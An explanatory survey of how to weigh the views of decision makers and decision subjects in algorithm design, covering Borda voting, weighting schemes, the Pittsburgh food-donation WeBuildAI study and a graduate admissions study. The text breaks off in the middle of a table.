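# Combining the views of decision makers and decision subjects in algorithm design

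## The question and the ways to weigh two groups

Banks, universities, hospitals and welfare offices use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a place, a donated organ or a payment. Some of these algorithms are statistical models trained on past cases, and others are point systems written by a committee. Somebody has to choose the rule, and at least two groups care about the choice: the decision makers and the decision subjects, who are the people affected. Combining their views means asking members of both groups what they want or think is right, then turning the answers into one rule. The methods come from voting theory, political philosophy and computer science.

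The technical literature on the subject is small, given its importance. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a paper on participatory machine learning (involving the people concerned in building a system), notes that few papers in that field deal with people whose values conflict.

### The lender and the applicant

When someone applies for a loan, the lender runs a model that estimates the chance of default and uses the estimate to set the terms or refuse. A *decision maker* is a person or body that makes or administers the decision the algorithm supports, here the lender and its staff. A *decision subject* is a person the decision is about, here the applicant. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) made much the same distinction in *Interpretable to Whom?*, but they called the people who decide "executors" and separated them from the clerks who only pass the decision on.

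The two sides have different things at stake. The lender makes thousands of loans and can absorb a bad one, while the applicant may be trying to buy the only house they will ever own. They also have different information. The lender has the repayment records of past borrowers, but the applicant knows that last year's missed payments followed a stay in hospital. They can also disagree about how much applicants should know about the system. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an applicant may want to learn how to get a lower risk score, and the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it.

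Lenders and applicants also see a model's errors differently. Lending to someone who defaults costs the lender money. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender a little interest and denies the applicant the loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 200 would default, and the model flags 200 people as bad risks, 120 of them correctly. The lender sees that 60% of the flags are right. An applicant who would repay cares about the risk of an undeserved refusal, which is 10% because the model wrongly flags 80 of the 800 good borrowers.

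One of these two numbers can be the same in two towns while the other differs. In a second town, 400 of 1,000 applicants would default. The model flags 400 people there, and 60% of those flags are correct, as in the first town. It also misses 40% of the defaulters in both towns. But in the second town it wrongly flags 160 of 600 good borrowers, or 27%, which gives them a complaint that the lender doesn't share.

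The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this kind of divergence the subject of a well-known tutorial on measures of fairness. According to *TL;DS*, a set of notes on the talk, a decision maker who uses a model to predict reoffending asks how many of the people labeled high-risk will reoffend, a defendant asks about the false positive rate, and society may ask whether the selected group is demographically balanced. Narayanan (2018) argued in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* that such disputes seem technical but involve weighty normative questions, and if he is right, a better model will not settle the disputes.

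The two groups can overlap. When a doctor uses a system to recommend a treatment, the patient is the decision subject but also makes the final decision about the treatment. Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and the medical professionals as executors, but call the point debatable. People also change groups over time, as when someone who applied five years ago now sits on the committee.

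### What there is to combine

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues the choices and assumptions, many of them implicit, that people make when they base decisions on predictions. Decision makers and decision subjects could both have a say in several of these choices.

One is the list of features, the facts about a person that the algorithm is allowed to use. Staff may want the model to include an applicant's postcode, while applicants may want it left out. A yes or no from each participant is enough here.

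Another is how bad participants consider each kind of error. Each participant says how many undeserved refusals are as bad as one default, which gives a number *r*. A lender who wants to minimize total harm should then refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If staff answer 5, the cut-off is about 17%; if applicants answer 1, it is 50%. Averaging the answers gives an *r* of 3 and a cut-off of 25%, but averaging the cut-offs gives 33%, so somebody has to decide which to treat as the average view.

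Participants can also set the weights in a score. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a simple recipe. Write each person's weights as a list of numbers, rescale every list to the same length so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers, and take the mean:

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{u}^{(i)}$$

Here *m* is the number of people and each *û* is one person's rescaled list. Because the score is a weighted sum, scoring a case with the mean weights gives the same result as averaging everyone's scores for it.

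Finally, people can rank whole policies or answer pairwise comparisons. In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two cases should be favoured, and a program infers the person's values from the answers. Ranking spares participants the technical detail, but Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that technical experts often fix the list of options in advance, so a participant who wants something else has no way to express it.

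### The Borda rule

An *aggregation rule* combines the voters' rankings into one result. A common rule is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century founder of voting theory. With *n* options, each voter's favourite gets *n* − 1 points, the next gets *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points wins.

The Borda count tends to reward options that few people hate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, 8, but the other 13 voters all put A last. The Borda scores are 24 for A, 44 for B, 38 for C and 20 for D, so B wins. C's supporters could object that C would beat every rival in a two-way contest, including B by 11 votes to 10. Theorists still disagree about whether B or C should win.

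The Borda rule has two weaknesses that matter for anyone who designs a consultation. First, voters can gain by ranking insincerely. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, C leads A by 10 points to 9, but if a voter who likes A best and C second ranks C last instead, A wins by 9 to 8. Second, an option that few voters want can change the winner. Seven voters give A, B and C 15, 14 and 13 points, and all rank a fourth option, X, last. If four of them move X up without changing their order of A, B and C, the totals become 11, 12 and 13, which reverses the result even though X still finishes last. An office that chooses which policies to list can therefore affect the winner by adding one that has no chance of winning.

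There are also methods that do without a ballot and calculate a compromise from what each party would gain or lose.

### One set of ballots, three winners

The Borda rule does not determine how much each ballot should count. Suppose an office must choose a policy for doubtful applications. Policy A rejects them, policy B sends them to a second reader, and policy C accepts them. Eighteen people, divided into three stakeholder groups, rank the policies. A stakeholder group is a set of people treated as one party when views are combined.

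| Stakeholder group | Members | Ranking | Points to A | Points to B | Points to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Applicants | 12 | C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Former applicants who now review | 3 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The points are those that each member gives.

Under *head-count weighting*, every participant counts the same. A gets 3 × 2 from the staff and 3 × 1 from the reviewers, for a total of 9. B gets 3 + 12 + 6 = 21. C wins with 12 × 2 = 24, all from applicants.

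*Equal group weighting* counts every group the same, whatever its size. It averages the members' points within each group, then averages the three group figures. A gets (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1, B gets (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and C gets (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.67, so B wins.

*Role weighting* gives groups different shares of influence based on their role, knowledge or stake. If the staff get 60% and the other two groups get 20% each, A wins with 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. B gets 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, and C gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

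| Scheme | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-count weighting | 9 | 21 | 24 | C |
| Equal group weighting | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | B |
| Role weighting, 60/20/20 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | A |

The groups' views are the same in every row, and only the weights differ. All three schemes use one formula, which *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) sets out for stakeholder groups in general. Each group's figure is multiplied by the group's weight, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights. Weights of 3, 12 and 3 give the head-count result, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the equal-group result, and weights of 60, 20 and 20 give the result in the last row. Population size is one of the weights the paper suggests, and here it gives the applicants two-thirds of the influence, though nobody set out to give them authority. The paper's claim that no stakeholder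 can dominate unless the weights explicitly encode higher authority is therefore too reassuring.

The winners are also less secure than the table suggests. C's win depends on turnout. With nine applicants, B and C tie, and with eight, B wins. A wins only if the staff hold more than half the weight, assuming the other two groups share the rest equally. The equal-group figures depend on how the groups are divided, and would change if the former applicants were counted as staff or as applicants.

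### Arguments for each scheme

The case for weighting by head count is that it gives each person equal standing. Voting theorists call the formal property anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* reports that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, and cites the political scientist Robert Dahl on the intrinsically equal worth of human beings. The familiar objection is the tyranny of the majority, in which a large group with a mild preference outvotes a small group for whom the matter is grave.

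Equal group weighting answers that objection by guaranteeing each group a share. In the example it raises the three staff from a sixth of the influence to a third, but one member of staff then counts for as much as four applicants. Equal weighting is also harder to justify when the groups are decision makers and decision subjects. Arguments for protecting minorities concern vulnerable ones, and one of the small groups here is the staff, who will run the system whatever the vote. Protecting them may still be reasonable on practical grounds, since staff who find a rule unworkable can cause it to fail.

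Role weighting is usually justified by expertise. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, consider it clear that medical professionals should count for more than ethicists in the design of a system that looks for cancerous cells in scans. Theory supports weighting by expertise when a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and people judge it independently. The best procedure is then to weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, so someone who is right 90% of the time outweighs five people who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends this known result to inputs other than votes. Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2024), in *A knapsack for collective decision-making*, modelled groups choosing among public projects with uncertain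 benefits. They found that both some bias towards the groups better placed to judge and having many groups improved the choice.

Numbers can make up for a lack of skill, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) surveys results on when many people together outperform a few. If 41 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, as often as the single expert. Votes are not independent when applicants all read the same online forum or staff trained in the same office.

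The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey raise a deeper objection in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should have their influence by persuading others in discussion. They allow an exception where everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know. This seems right. In the loan case, the lender's analysts deserve extra weight on whether postcode predicts default, but they have no special competence to judge how many undeserved refusals one default is worth.

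Brighouse and Fleurbaey would weight by stake instead: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They define a person's stake as how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests, and strong feelings alone do not create one. On this view, equal votes are correct when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. They also prove a small theorem about choices between two options. If each voter's weight equals the difference the choice makes to their interests, and everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted vote picks the option with the greater sum of interests. This is because the side with more weight has more to gain in total. The measure of interests can give extra priority to people who are badly off.

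These weights are hard to measure because they must be worked out afresh for every pair of options and, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede, measuring stakes requires a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, accept weighting votes by how much a decision affects a person, but reject adjusting the weights to promote social justice. They also reject a rival proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Their own view might seem to give the rich more votes, because the rich have interests in so many decisions. They reply that a large sum of money need not be a strong interest and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, but they grant that some rich people would sometimes have more influence.

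Stake and expertise can both justify role weighting, but they can favour different groups. Expertise favours the staff, while stake favours the applicants in most decisions about loans or places. If the applicants get the 60% share in the example, B and C tie at 1.2, with A far behind.

### Who sets the weights

In practice, developers usually decide how much weight each group gets. Jauhar and colleagues point out that weighting everyone equally is also a decision made by project managers. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder, what part each would play and whether the participants had to agree.

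If the eighteen people above voted on which weighting scheme to use, each scheme would win when its own weights were used to count the votes. Each person knows which policy each scheme produces, so they rank the schemes as they ranked the policies. The staff rank role weighting first, then equal group weighting, then head-count weighting. The applicants rank them in reverse, and the former applicants put equal group weighting first and role weighting second. Head-count weighting wins if each person's vote counts equally, equal group weighting wins if each group counts equally, and role weighting wins if the groups are weighted 60/20/20.

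Political philosophers call a version of this the boundary problem. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) illustrates it with a referendum on who should have a say. Someone must first decide who may vote in that referendum, and so on without end. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) lists the main proposals for stopping the regress, which give a say to everyone a decision affects, to everyone subjected to it, or to people who share national, social or cultural ties. The choice matters for a loan, because a refusal affects the applicant's children but is addressed only to the applicant. These principles mainly determine who gets a say, and leave open how much each person's say counts.

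Jauhar and colleagues borrow a more practical test from management research. They consider a party's power to impose its will, the legitimacy of its influence, the urgency of its claim and the harm it might suffer, and treat a party with two or more of these attributes as an important stakeholder. Counting power in a party's favour is awkward when the purpose is to share power, and they would rank it last when deciding at which stage a party should take part. They accept that the classifications are subjective and that project managers have the authority to make them. For more certainty, they suggest defining the legitimate stakeholders in statute, but this passes the decision to a legislature that was itself elected under weights someone else had set.

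## Food donations in Pittsburgh: votes weighted by role

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that finds takers for surplus food. When a shop or caterer has food about to expire, a staff member called a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, began building an algorithm with the charity to help dispatchers choose. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors each supplied a model of their own views, and how they proposed giving the models unequal votes.

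The dispatchers are the decision makers here, and the recipient organisations are the decision subjects. Volunteers and donors are harder to classify. They don't choose the recipient, but a volunteer has to drive to whichever one the dispatcher picks.

On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, which nobody had intended. Dispatchers were more likely to think of organisations they had used recently, and they often did what was convenient. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly. But donors are often in wealthy areas, so sending more food to poor ones could mean longer drives. The staff didn't know how to balance fairer distribution against longer drives, and the researchers asked the people involved.

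All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. The charity emailed its contacts to find the others, and the researchers answered people in the order they wrote in, taking at most eight per group. They recruited eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. The work took a year, and participants earned $10 an hour. Fifteen of the 23 participants finished it, and the other eight left after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules changed.

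### Fitting a model to a person's answers

To list the facts on which people could base a choice, the researchers used interviews that Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had held with the charity's stakeholders for an earlier study. The list has eight items: the travel time, the number of clients the organisation serves, the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood, the weeks since its last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and the type of food. The researchers left out the organisation's type and address, because participants might have guessed the clients' race, gender or age from them.

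In the first session each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. A program made up two recipients at random, and the participant said which should get the donation. The researchers then fitted a model to each person's answers. The model gives each fact a weight and adds up the weighted facts to score a possible match:

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

Here *x* is the list of facts about the match, *β* is person *i*'s list of weights and *μ* is the score, or utility.

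People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a standard model of choice that allows for wavering. It assumes that when someone looks at an option, the utility they perceive varies at random around its usual value, following a bell curve. They choose whichever option seems better at that moment. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers, sets the variance of each bell curve at one half. The difference between two options then has a variance of 1, and the chance that person *i* prefers *x* to *y* is

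$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\big(\mu_i(x) - \mu_i(y)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and 1.5 for poverty, on scales where 60 minutes and 60% poverty each count as 1. Pantry A is 15 minutes away in an area with 12% poverty. Pantry B is 30 minutes away in an area with 48% poverty. A scores −2 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.2, and B scores −2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The gap is 0.4 and Φ(0.4) is about 0.66, so the model predicts that this volunteer would choose B about two times in three. In practice the weights are unknown, so a program adjusts them step by step until the model gives the volunteer's answers the highest probability it can.

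Lee and colleagues interpret each answer as a judgement about what does the most good for society, not what would suit the person answering. The recipients in the questions are imaginary, which encourages people to answer this way. Still, a director who thinks large pantries deserve more food may run one, so the answer could also reflect self-interest.

Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. A linear model can't represent this preference, because a single weight for size makes the score either rise or fall steadily as size increases. The researchers tried squared terms, which allow a peak in the middle, as well as decision trees and a neural network. They kept the linear model because it predicted answers well and was the easiest to explain.

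### A scoring rule written by hand

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules. They gave points to each factor, tried the result on three to five pairs of recipients and adjusted it. Some changed their minds as they did this. One volunteer, who had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit their models.

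In the third session the remaining fifteen participants chose between their two models. The researchers drew both as graphs and labelled them X and Y, so nobody would favour one method over the other. They also asked 50 new questions and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

For the 14 people with complete answers, the fitted models matched 83% of the new choices on average, and the hand-written rules matched 78%. But one volunteer's fitted model matched only 56% of her answers, little better than chance, while her own rule matched 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted models because many people had updated those last.

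The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over a fitted model, even though the rule matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he distrusted his case-by-case answers. One of the charity's employees chose the fitted model instead. Her hand-written rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought of daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She called her rule idealistic. The way researchers ask the question can therefore change the view they record, and a person may not have a single "true" view to find.

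### An election for every donation

Once the models exist, they can vote on questions that the people they represent never see. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this virtual democracy in a companion paper on the theory, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. When a donation comes in, the program removes recipients that are closed or can't take that type of food. Each of the 23 models then scores and ranks the remaining recipients, of which there may be hundreds. The program combines the rankings using the Borda rule and shows the dispatcher the top twelve. This process took about five seconds per donation.

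Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it tolerates errors in the models' predictions. They assumed that each predicted ranking is the person's true ranking with some pairs in the wrong order, and that each additional wrong pair makes a prediction less likely by a constant factor. They proved that if two options have average Borda scores that are far enough apart, the chance that the errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow the majority in each two-way contest lack this protection. This is because swapping two neighbours in one person's ranking of 300 recipients changes each one's Borda total by only one point, but reverses that person's vote in the contest between them.

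However, the theorem assumes that all votes count equally, and the Pittsburgh system weighted votes by role. Errors cancel out less well when a few models carry much of the weight. With the weights the participants proposed, random errors average out about as well as they would among 12 equal voters, not 23. Kahng and colleagues also put the models' accuracy at about 90%, but the models achieved 83% on the new questions.

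The screen showed the dispatcher each recipient's Borda score and average rank within each stakeholder group. Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often included none of these first choices. This is likely with hundreds of options, because the Borda rule ranks broadly acceptable options highly.

Almost all the participants were glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision. A dispatcher may know things that are not in the database. One employee gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and bakes peach pies. But this arrangement gives the decision makers more power, because the staff had a share of the vote and could then pick any of the twelve recipients on the list, or presumably none of them.

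### Forty-six votes for three employees

The researchers asked participants whether every group's opinion should count equally, first at a five-person workshop where every group was represented and later in individual interviews. All but one participant wanted votes weighted by role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, the recipient organisations 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%.

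The program treats these percentages as 100 votes and divides each group's votes equally among its members. The three employees share 46 votes, so each gets about 15.3. The eight recipient organisations share 24 votes (3 each), the six volunteers share 19 (about 3.2 each), and the six donors share 11 (about 1.8 each). One employee therefore has about as many votes as five recipient organisations or eight donors. The employee who chose the model that favoured short trips over the one that favoured poor areas was deciding how to cast about 15% of the total vote.

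The other two schemes would have divided the same 100 votes as follows.

| Stakeholder group | Models | Role weighting (used) | Equal group weighting | Head-count weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 (15.3 each) | 25 (8.3 each) | 13 (4.3 each) |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 (3.0 each) | 25 (3.1 each) | 35 (4.3 each) |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 (3.2 each) | 25 (4.2 each) | 26 (4.3 each) |
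| Donors | 6 | 11 (1.8 each) | 25 (4.2 each) | 26 (4.3 each) |

Compared with equal group weighting, role weighting gives the staff 21 more votes, of which 14 come from the donors, six from the volunteers and one from the recipient organisations. The recipient organisations have 11 fewer votes than they would under a head count, but they would have had those votes only because the researchers happened to recruit eight of them.

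The participants proposed the weights themselves, and 13 of the 15 gave the staff the largest share. At most three of those 13 can have been staff, so at least ten people from outside the staff chose to give their own group less power than the staff. Fourteen of the 15 put the donors last or tied for last, including the donors themselves. The participants agreed so closely on the order of the groups that the method of combining their proposals hardly affected it. The exact percentages are less secure, because they are averages that count every proposal equally, and a different way of counting could change them.

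The reasons people gave are more open to question. They thought the staff should count most because the staff manage the operation and know the whole system. That expertise helps with questions such as whether volunteers will accept a 40-minute drive, but it does not settle the question the charity had asked for help with, which was how much extra driving is worth accepting to get food to a poorer neighbourhood. The case for giving donors little weight is stronger because they have little stake in the outcome, with no further part in what happens to the food once it leaves the shop.

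A group's share of the votes may also differ from the share of decisions that match its preferences. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers studied a related method that averages people's preferences and found that a 30% minority gets the outcome it prefers in fewer than 30% of decisions. The Pittsburgh program adds up rankings instead, so the result doesn't directly apply. The staff's models gave travel time and the time since the last donation much more weight than any other factor, whereas the other three groups tended to spread their weight more evenly over every factor except size. If those three groups rank recipients alike, they can outvote the staff by 54 to 46.

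### The algorithm against the dispatchers

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 169 donors between March and August 2018. Of the 380 eligible recipient organisations, 277 had received at least one donation. For each donation, the researchers compared the recipient the dispatcher had chosen, the one the algorithm would have chosen, and one picked at random.

They measured evenness with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all.

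| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 | |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 | |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 | |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | |

When dispatchers assigned the donations, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the total. In a simulation, the algorithm would have given them about 20%. It also sent more food to poor areas, and trips were slightly shorter, although the charity had feared longer drives.

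This is good evidence that the charity could have improved on its dispatchers' decisions, but much weaker evidence for the value of the voting. The dispatchers were hard-pressed and worked from memory, so it was not difficult to distribute donations more evenly than they did. Random choice, which required no consultation, spread the donations more evenly than the algorithm did. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) developed another matching algorithm from the charity's data and also reported a large improvement in fairness over current practice.

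The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or couldn't take the food, but it didn't account for recipients that didn't answer the phone. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the dispatch software that the charity uses, explains in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* that on busy days a donation may go to the first organisation that answers. Some organisations may have received little in 2018 because nobody could reach them, and an algorithm that ranked them first would not have solved this problem.

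The main limitation of the test is that it compares only one set of weights with the dispatchers, so we cannot tell whether giving the staff 46% led to better or worse choices than giving every group 25%. The outcomes might have been similar, since every group's average model favoured short trips and poorer areas, and any mixture of those models would too. The groups differed over how to balance the factors, so the weights would matter most when the choice is between a nearby recipient and a needier one further away.

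No later study seems to have rerun the test with equal weights, though doing so would have taken little work. The models and records already existed, and at five seconds per donation the computer would have needed about two and a half hours. When Procaccia presented the project in his 2026 lecture, he still showed the results of the 2019 test.

### Who was missing, and what the participants thought

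Lee and colleagues give several reasons for not asking the people who eat the food. Recipient organisations don't usually tell clients where their food comes from, so clients know little about how the service works and could not easily weigh its effects on drivers or donors. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for their clients, and said they would try to include clients later.

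The first reason would justify leaving clients out of questions about logistics, but it is a weaker reason to leave them out of deciding how much need should count, since they are the ones in need. Pantry staff also have their own concerns, such as how much work a delivery creates. One of the eight representatives of recipient organisations worked at an animal shelter.

The participants were few and self-selected. All were white except one, who was Asian, which the researchers say reflects the population of volunteers and charity staff in Pittsburgh. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had a degree, and the average household income was $65,700. The three employees were the whole staff that oversaw matching, so no colleague was left out, but the eight recipient organisations represented about 380. Recruiting a different eight might have changed the recipients' side of the vote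 considerably.

Voters can gain by ranking insincerely under the Borda rule, but Lee and colleagues thought this virtually impossible for their participants, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations and no one can foresee the effect of changing it. That seems right for anyone who wants one particular donation, but it is less convincing for an organisation with a lasting interest. A pantry in a very poor area, for example, could exaggerate the importance of poverty and gain a little from every vote. It would not gain much with 3% of the votes, and the researchers accept that the question needs testing in practice.

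Most participants were pleased. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight thought better of the charity. But the participants had volunteered for the study and helped build the algorithm they were judging, and the researchers who built it with them conducted the interviews. People who had no part in building it might react less warmly.

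One volunteer, a woman in her twenties, instead came to trust the charity less. The researchers showed everyone the average model for each group, and she saw that the staff gave much less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food. She concluded that they held different principles from hers. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had made it together, and she was glad that a person would check the results, but she wondered whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had. Her case shows that openness can reduce trust. If the researchers had hidden the group models, she would probably have thought better of the charity, but only because she wouldn't have known how much its staff's priorities differed from hers.

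The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned from the same display that some volunteers gave the recipient's needs just as much weight. One employee suspected that she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. The employees also discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. A charity could learn these things from the models without using them to vote.

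### What the charity uses now

The researchers built their screen into the charity's existing software and planned to try it in daily use. The tool that eventually reached the dispatchers was simpler. Food Rescue Hero described this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, in July 2024. It grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on the Pittsburgh study, and a colleague. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the others, favouring those that are near the donor or haven't received food for a while. Food Rescue Hero didn't mention personal models or voting in its description.

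Distance and time since the last donation are close to the two factors that the staff's models had weighted most heavily. The published description doesn't include the poverty, income and food-access figures that the disappointed volunteer cared about. Food Rescue Hero considered using data on food insecurity by postal area, but left it out because the data had gaps in some of the places where its partners work. The ranking is closer to the staff's priorities than to those of the other groups, without anyone having had to vote for it, though this may be because of the gaps in the data rather than because the staff won an argument. Had the models been used, they would have kept voting according to the views their owners held around 2018.

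The tool seems to spread food more widely. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports that rescues to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. Ridge gives no figures for similar sites without the tool, and numbers that start very low tend to rise somewhat anyway. Dispatchers still make the decision, and Ridge argues that they should, because they know things such as when the manager of a community centre collects her daughter from school.

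Later research at 412 Food Rescue has dealt mainly with volunteers. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes a system for handling the uncertainty of relying on them. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, in use since May 2025, that uses a language model to sort the comments volunteers leave after a trip. The tool alerts staff to donors and recipients that cause repeated problems and suggests corrections to driving directions. Volunteers can influence the service through their comments, but staff decide what to do about each complaint.

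Alexandros Psomas, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, later helped build a matching system without votes. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes this work with an Indiana charity that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. The program, in use since April 2024, finds the food banks nearest to the driver's starting point and destination. It offers the load to whichever of the two has received less food per food-insecure person in its area. The designers chose this measure of fairness themselves, but it counts every person who needs food equally. In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the food influenced the vote only through other people's opinions of what they needed. Mertzanidis and colleagues proved that the program never sends a driver more than three times as far as the shortest route that passes a food bank. In their simulations for Indiana, drivers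 went 12% further than that route on average.

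## Graduate admissions: faculty and students want different errors avoided

Most graduate schools in the United States judge master's applicants on their whole application, usually through faculty committees. In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) asked seven faculty members and nine master's students at a public university to build models of how admissions should work. Min Kyung Lee, who had earlier led the Pittsburgh study, also worked on this experiment. The faculty are the decision makers, and the students represent the decision subjects, although all nine had already been admitted.

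The researchers wanted the models to help participants see patterns in past decisions and discuss how committees should decide in future. They did not intend the models for use in admitting applicants.

### Models built from old decisions

The graduate school supplied anonymous records of 2,207 people who applied for master's study in one discipline between 2013 and 2019, with the committee's decision on each. The researchers reduced each application to 18 features, including three scores from the GRE (a standardised test for graduate applicants), grades, the ranking of the applicant's college, degrees held, several kinds of award, years of work experience, and whether the applicant was the first in the family to earn a degree. The researchers could not use essays or letters of recommendation because of privacy rules. Committees were not allowed to consider gender or ethnicity, but the researchers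 included both so that participants could discuss them.

Faculty and students met separately by video, in two sessions for each group. Each session had three to five people and lasted up to two and a half hours. Participants first chose privately which features a model should use, then discussed their choices and settled each feature by majority vote, with the facilitator breaking ties. A program trained a linear model for each person's list of features and another for the group's list. Participants could then compare the models' predictions with the committee's decisions.

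Participants had less control here than in Pittsburgh, because they chose the features but the program learned the weights from the committees' past decisions. Including a feature therefore meant letting the model use it as past committees had, which might not be what the participant wanted. One student left out first-generation status, but after seeing that the group's model did not penalise first-generation applicants, she said she would have included it. Several others asked to set the weights themselves.

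### Why the groups met separately

Some of the students had taken or might later take a course with one of the faculty participants. The researchers kept the groups apart so that this difference in power would not stop students from speaking freely.

Because faculty and students met in separate sessions, neither group heard the other's reasons. Faculty who worried about admitting weak students didn't have to respond to students who remembered waiting for a decision, and students didn't hear what happens when someone struggles on the course. The study produced separate group models for faculty and students, but no joint model. Zhang and colleagues accept that mixed sessions might have led to different models.

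Holding separate sessions for faculty and students still left power differences within each group. One faculty member said afterwards that it had hurt her to hear a colleague defend the GRE, and that she had looked away from the screen. She thought the test was unfair to people such as a Blackfeet applicant from rural Montana, who would have little access to test preparation. She pointed out that the faculty in the session differed in seniority and admissions experience. This surprised the researchers, who had planned only for the gap between faculty and students. They suggest letting colleagues follow up under pseudonyms, or pairing people who gave similar answers before widening the discussion.

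What people said in the group could also differ from what they had chosen in private. Students talked fairly openly about gender and ethnicity, while the faculty discussion of both soon stalled. Yet four of the seven faculty members had included gender in their private lists, compared with one of the nine students, and five faculty members had included ethnicity, compared with four students. Someone who heard only the discussions might have wrongly concluded that students were more likely to include this information. The lists need interpreting too, since at least one faculty member wanted the information only to monitor diversity, and one student left gender out because the records allowed only "male" and "female".

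### What they agreed on

Almost everyone said they wanted a diverse class. All 16 participants included work experience, and all but one included first-generation status. All 16 opposed a fully automated system, but students and faculty wanted different kinds of help from software. Students suggested tools to make reviewers notice their own biases, and faculty suggested tools to save reviewers time, such as summaries of applications.

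The student and faculty majorities agreed on 13 of the 18 features. Zhang and colleagues did not combine the two groups' choices, but their figures show how a vote on the other five would have turned out. In the table, a feature stays in if it has more than half of the weighted vote.

| Feature | Students for | Faculty for | Head-count weighting | Equal group weighting | 70% faculty, 30% students |
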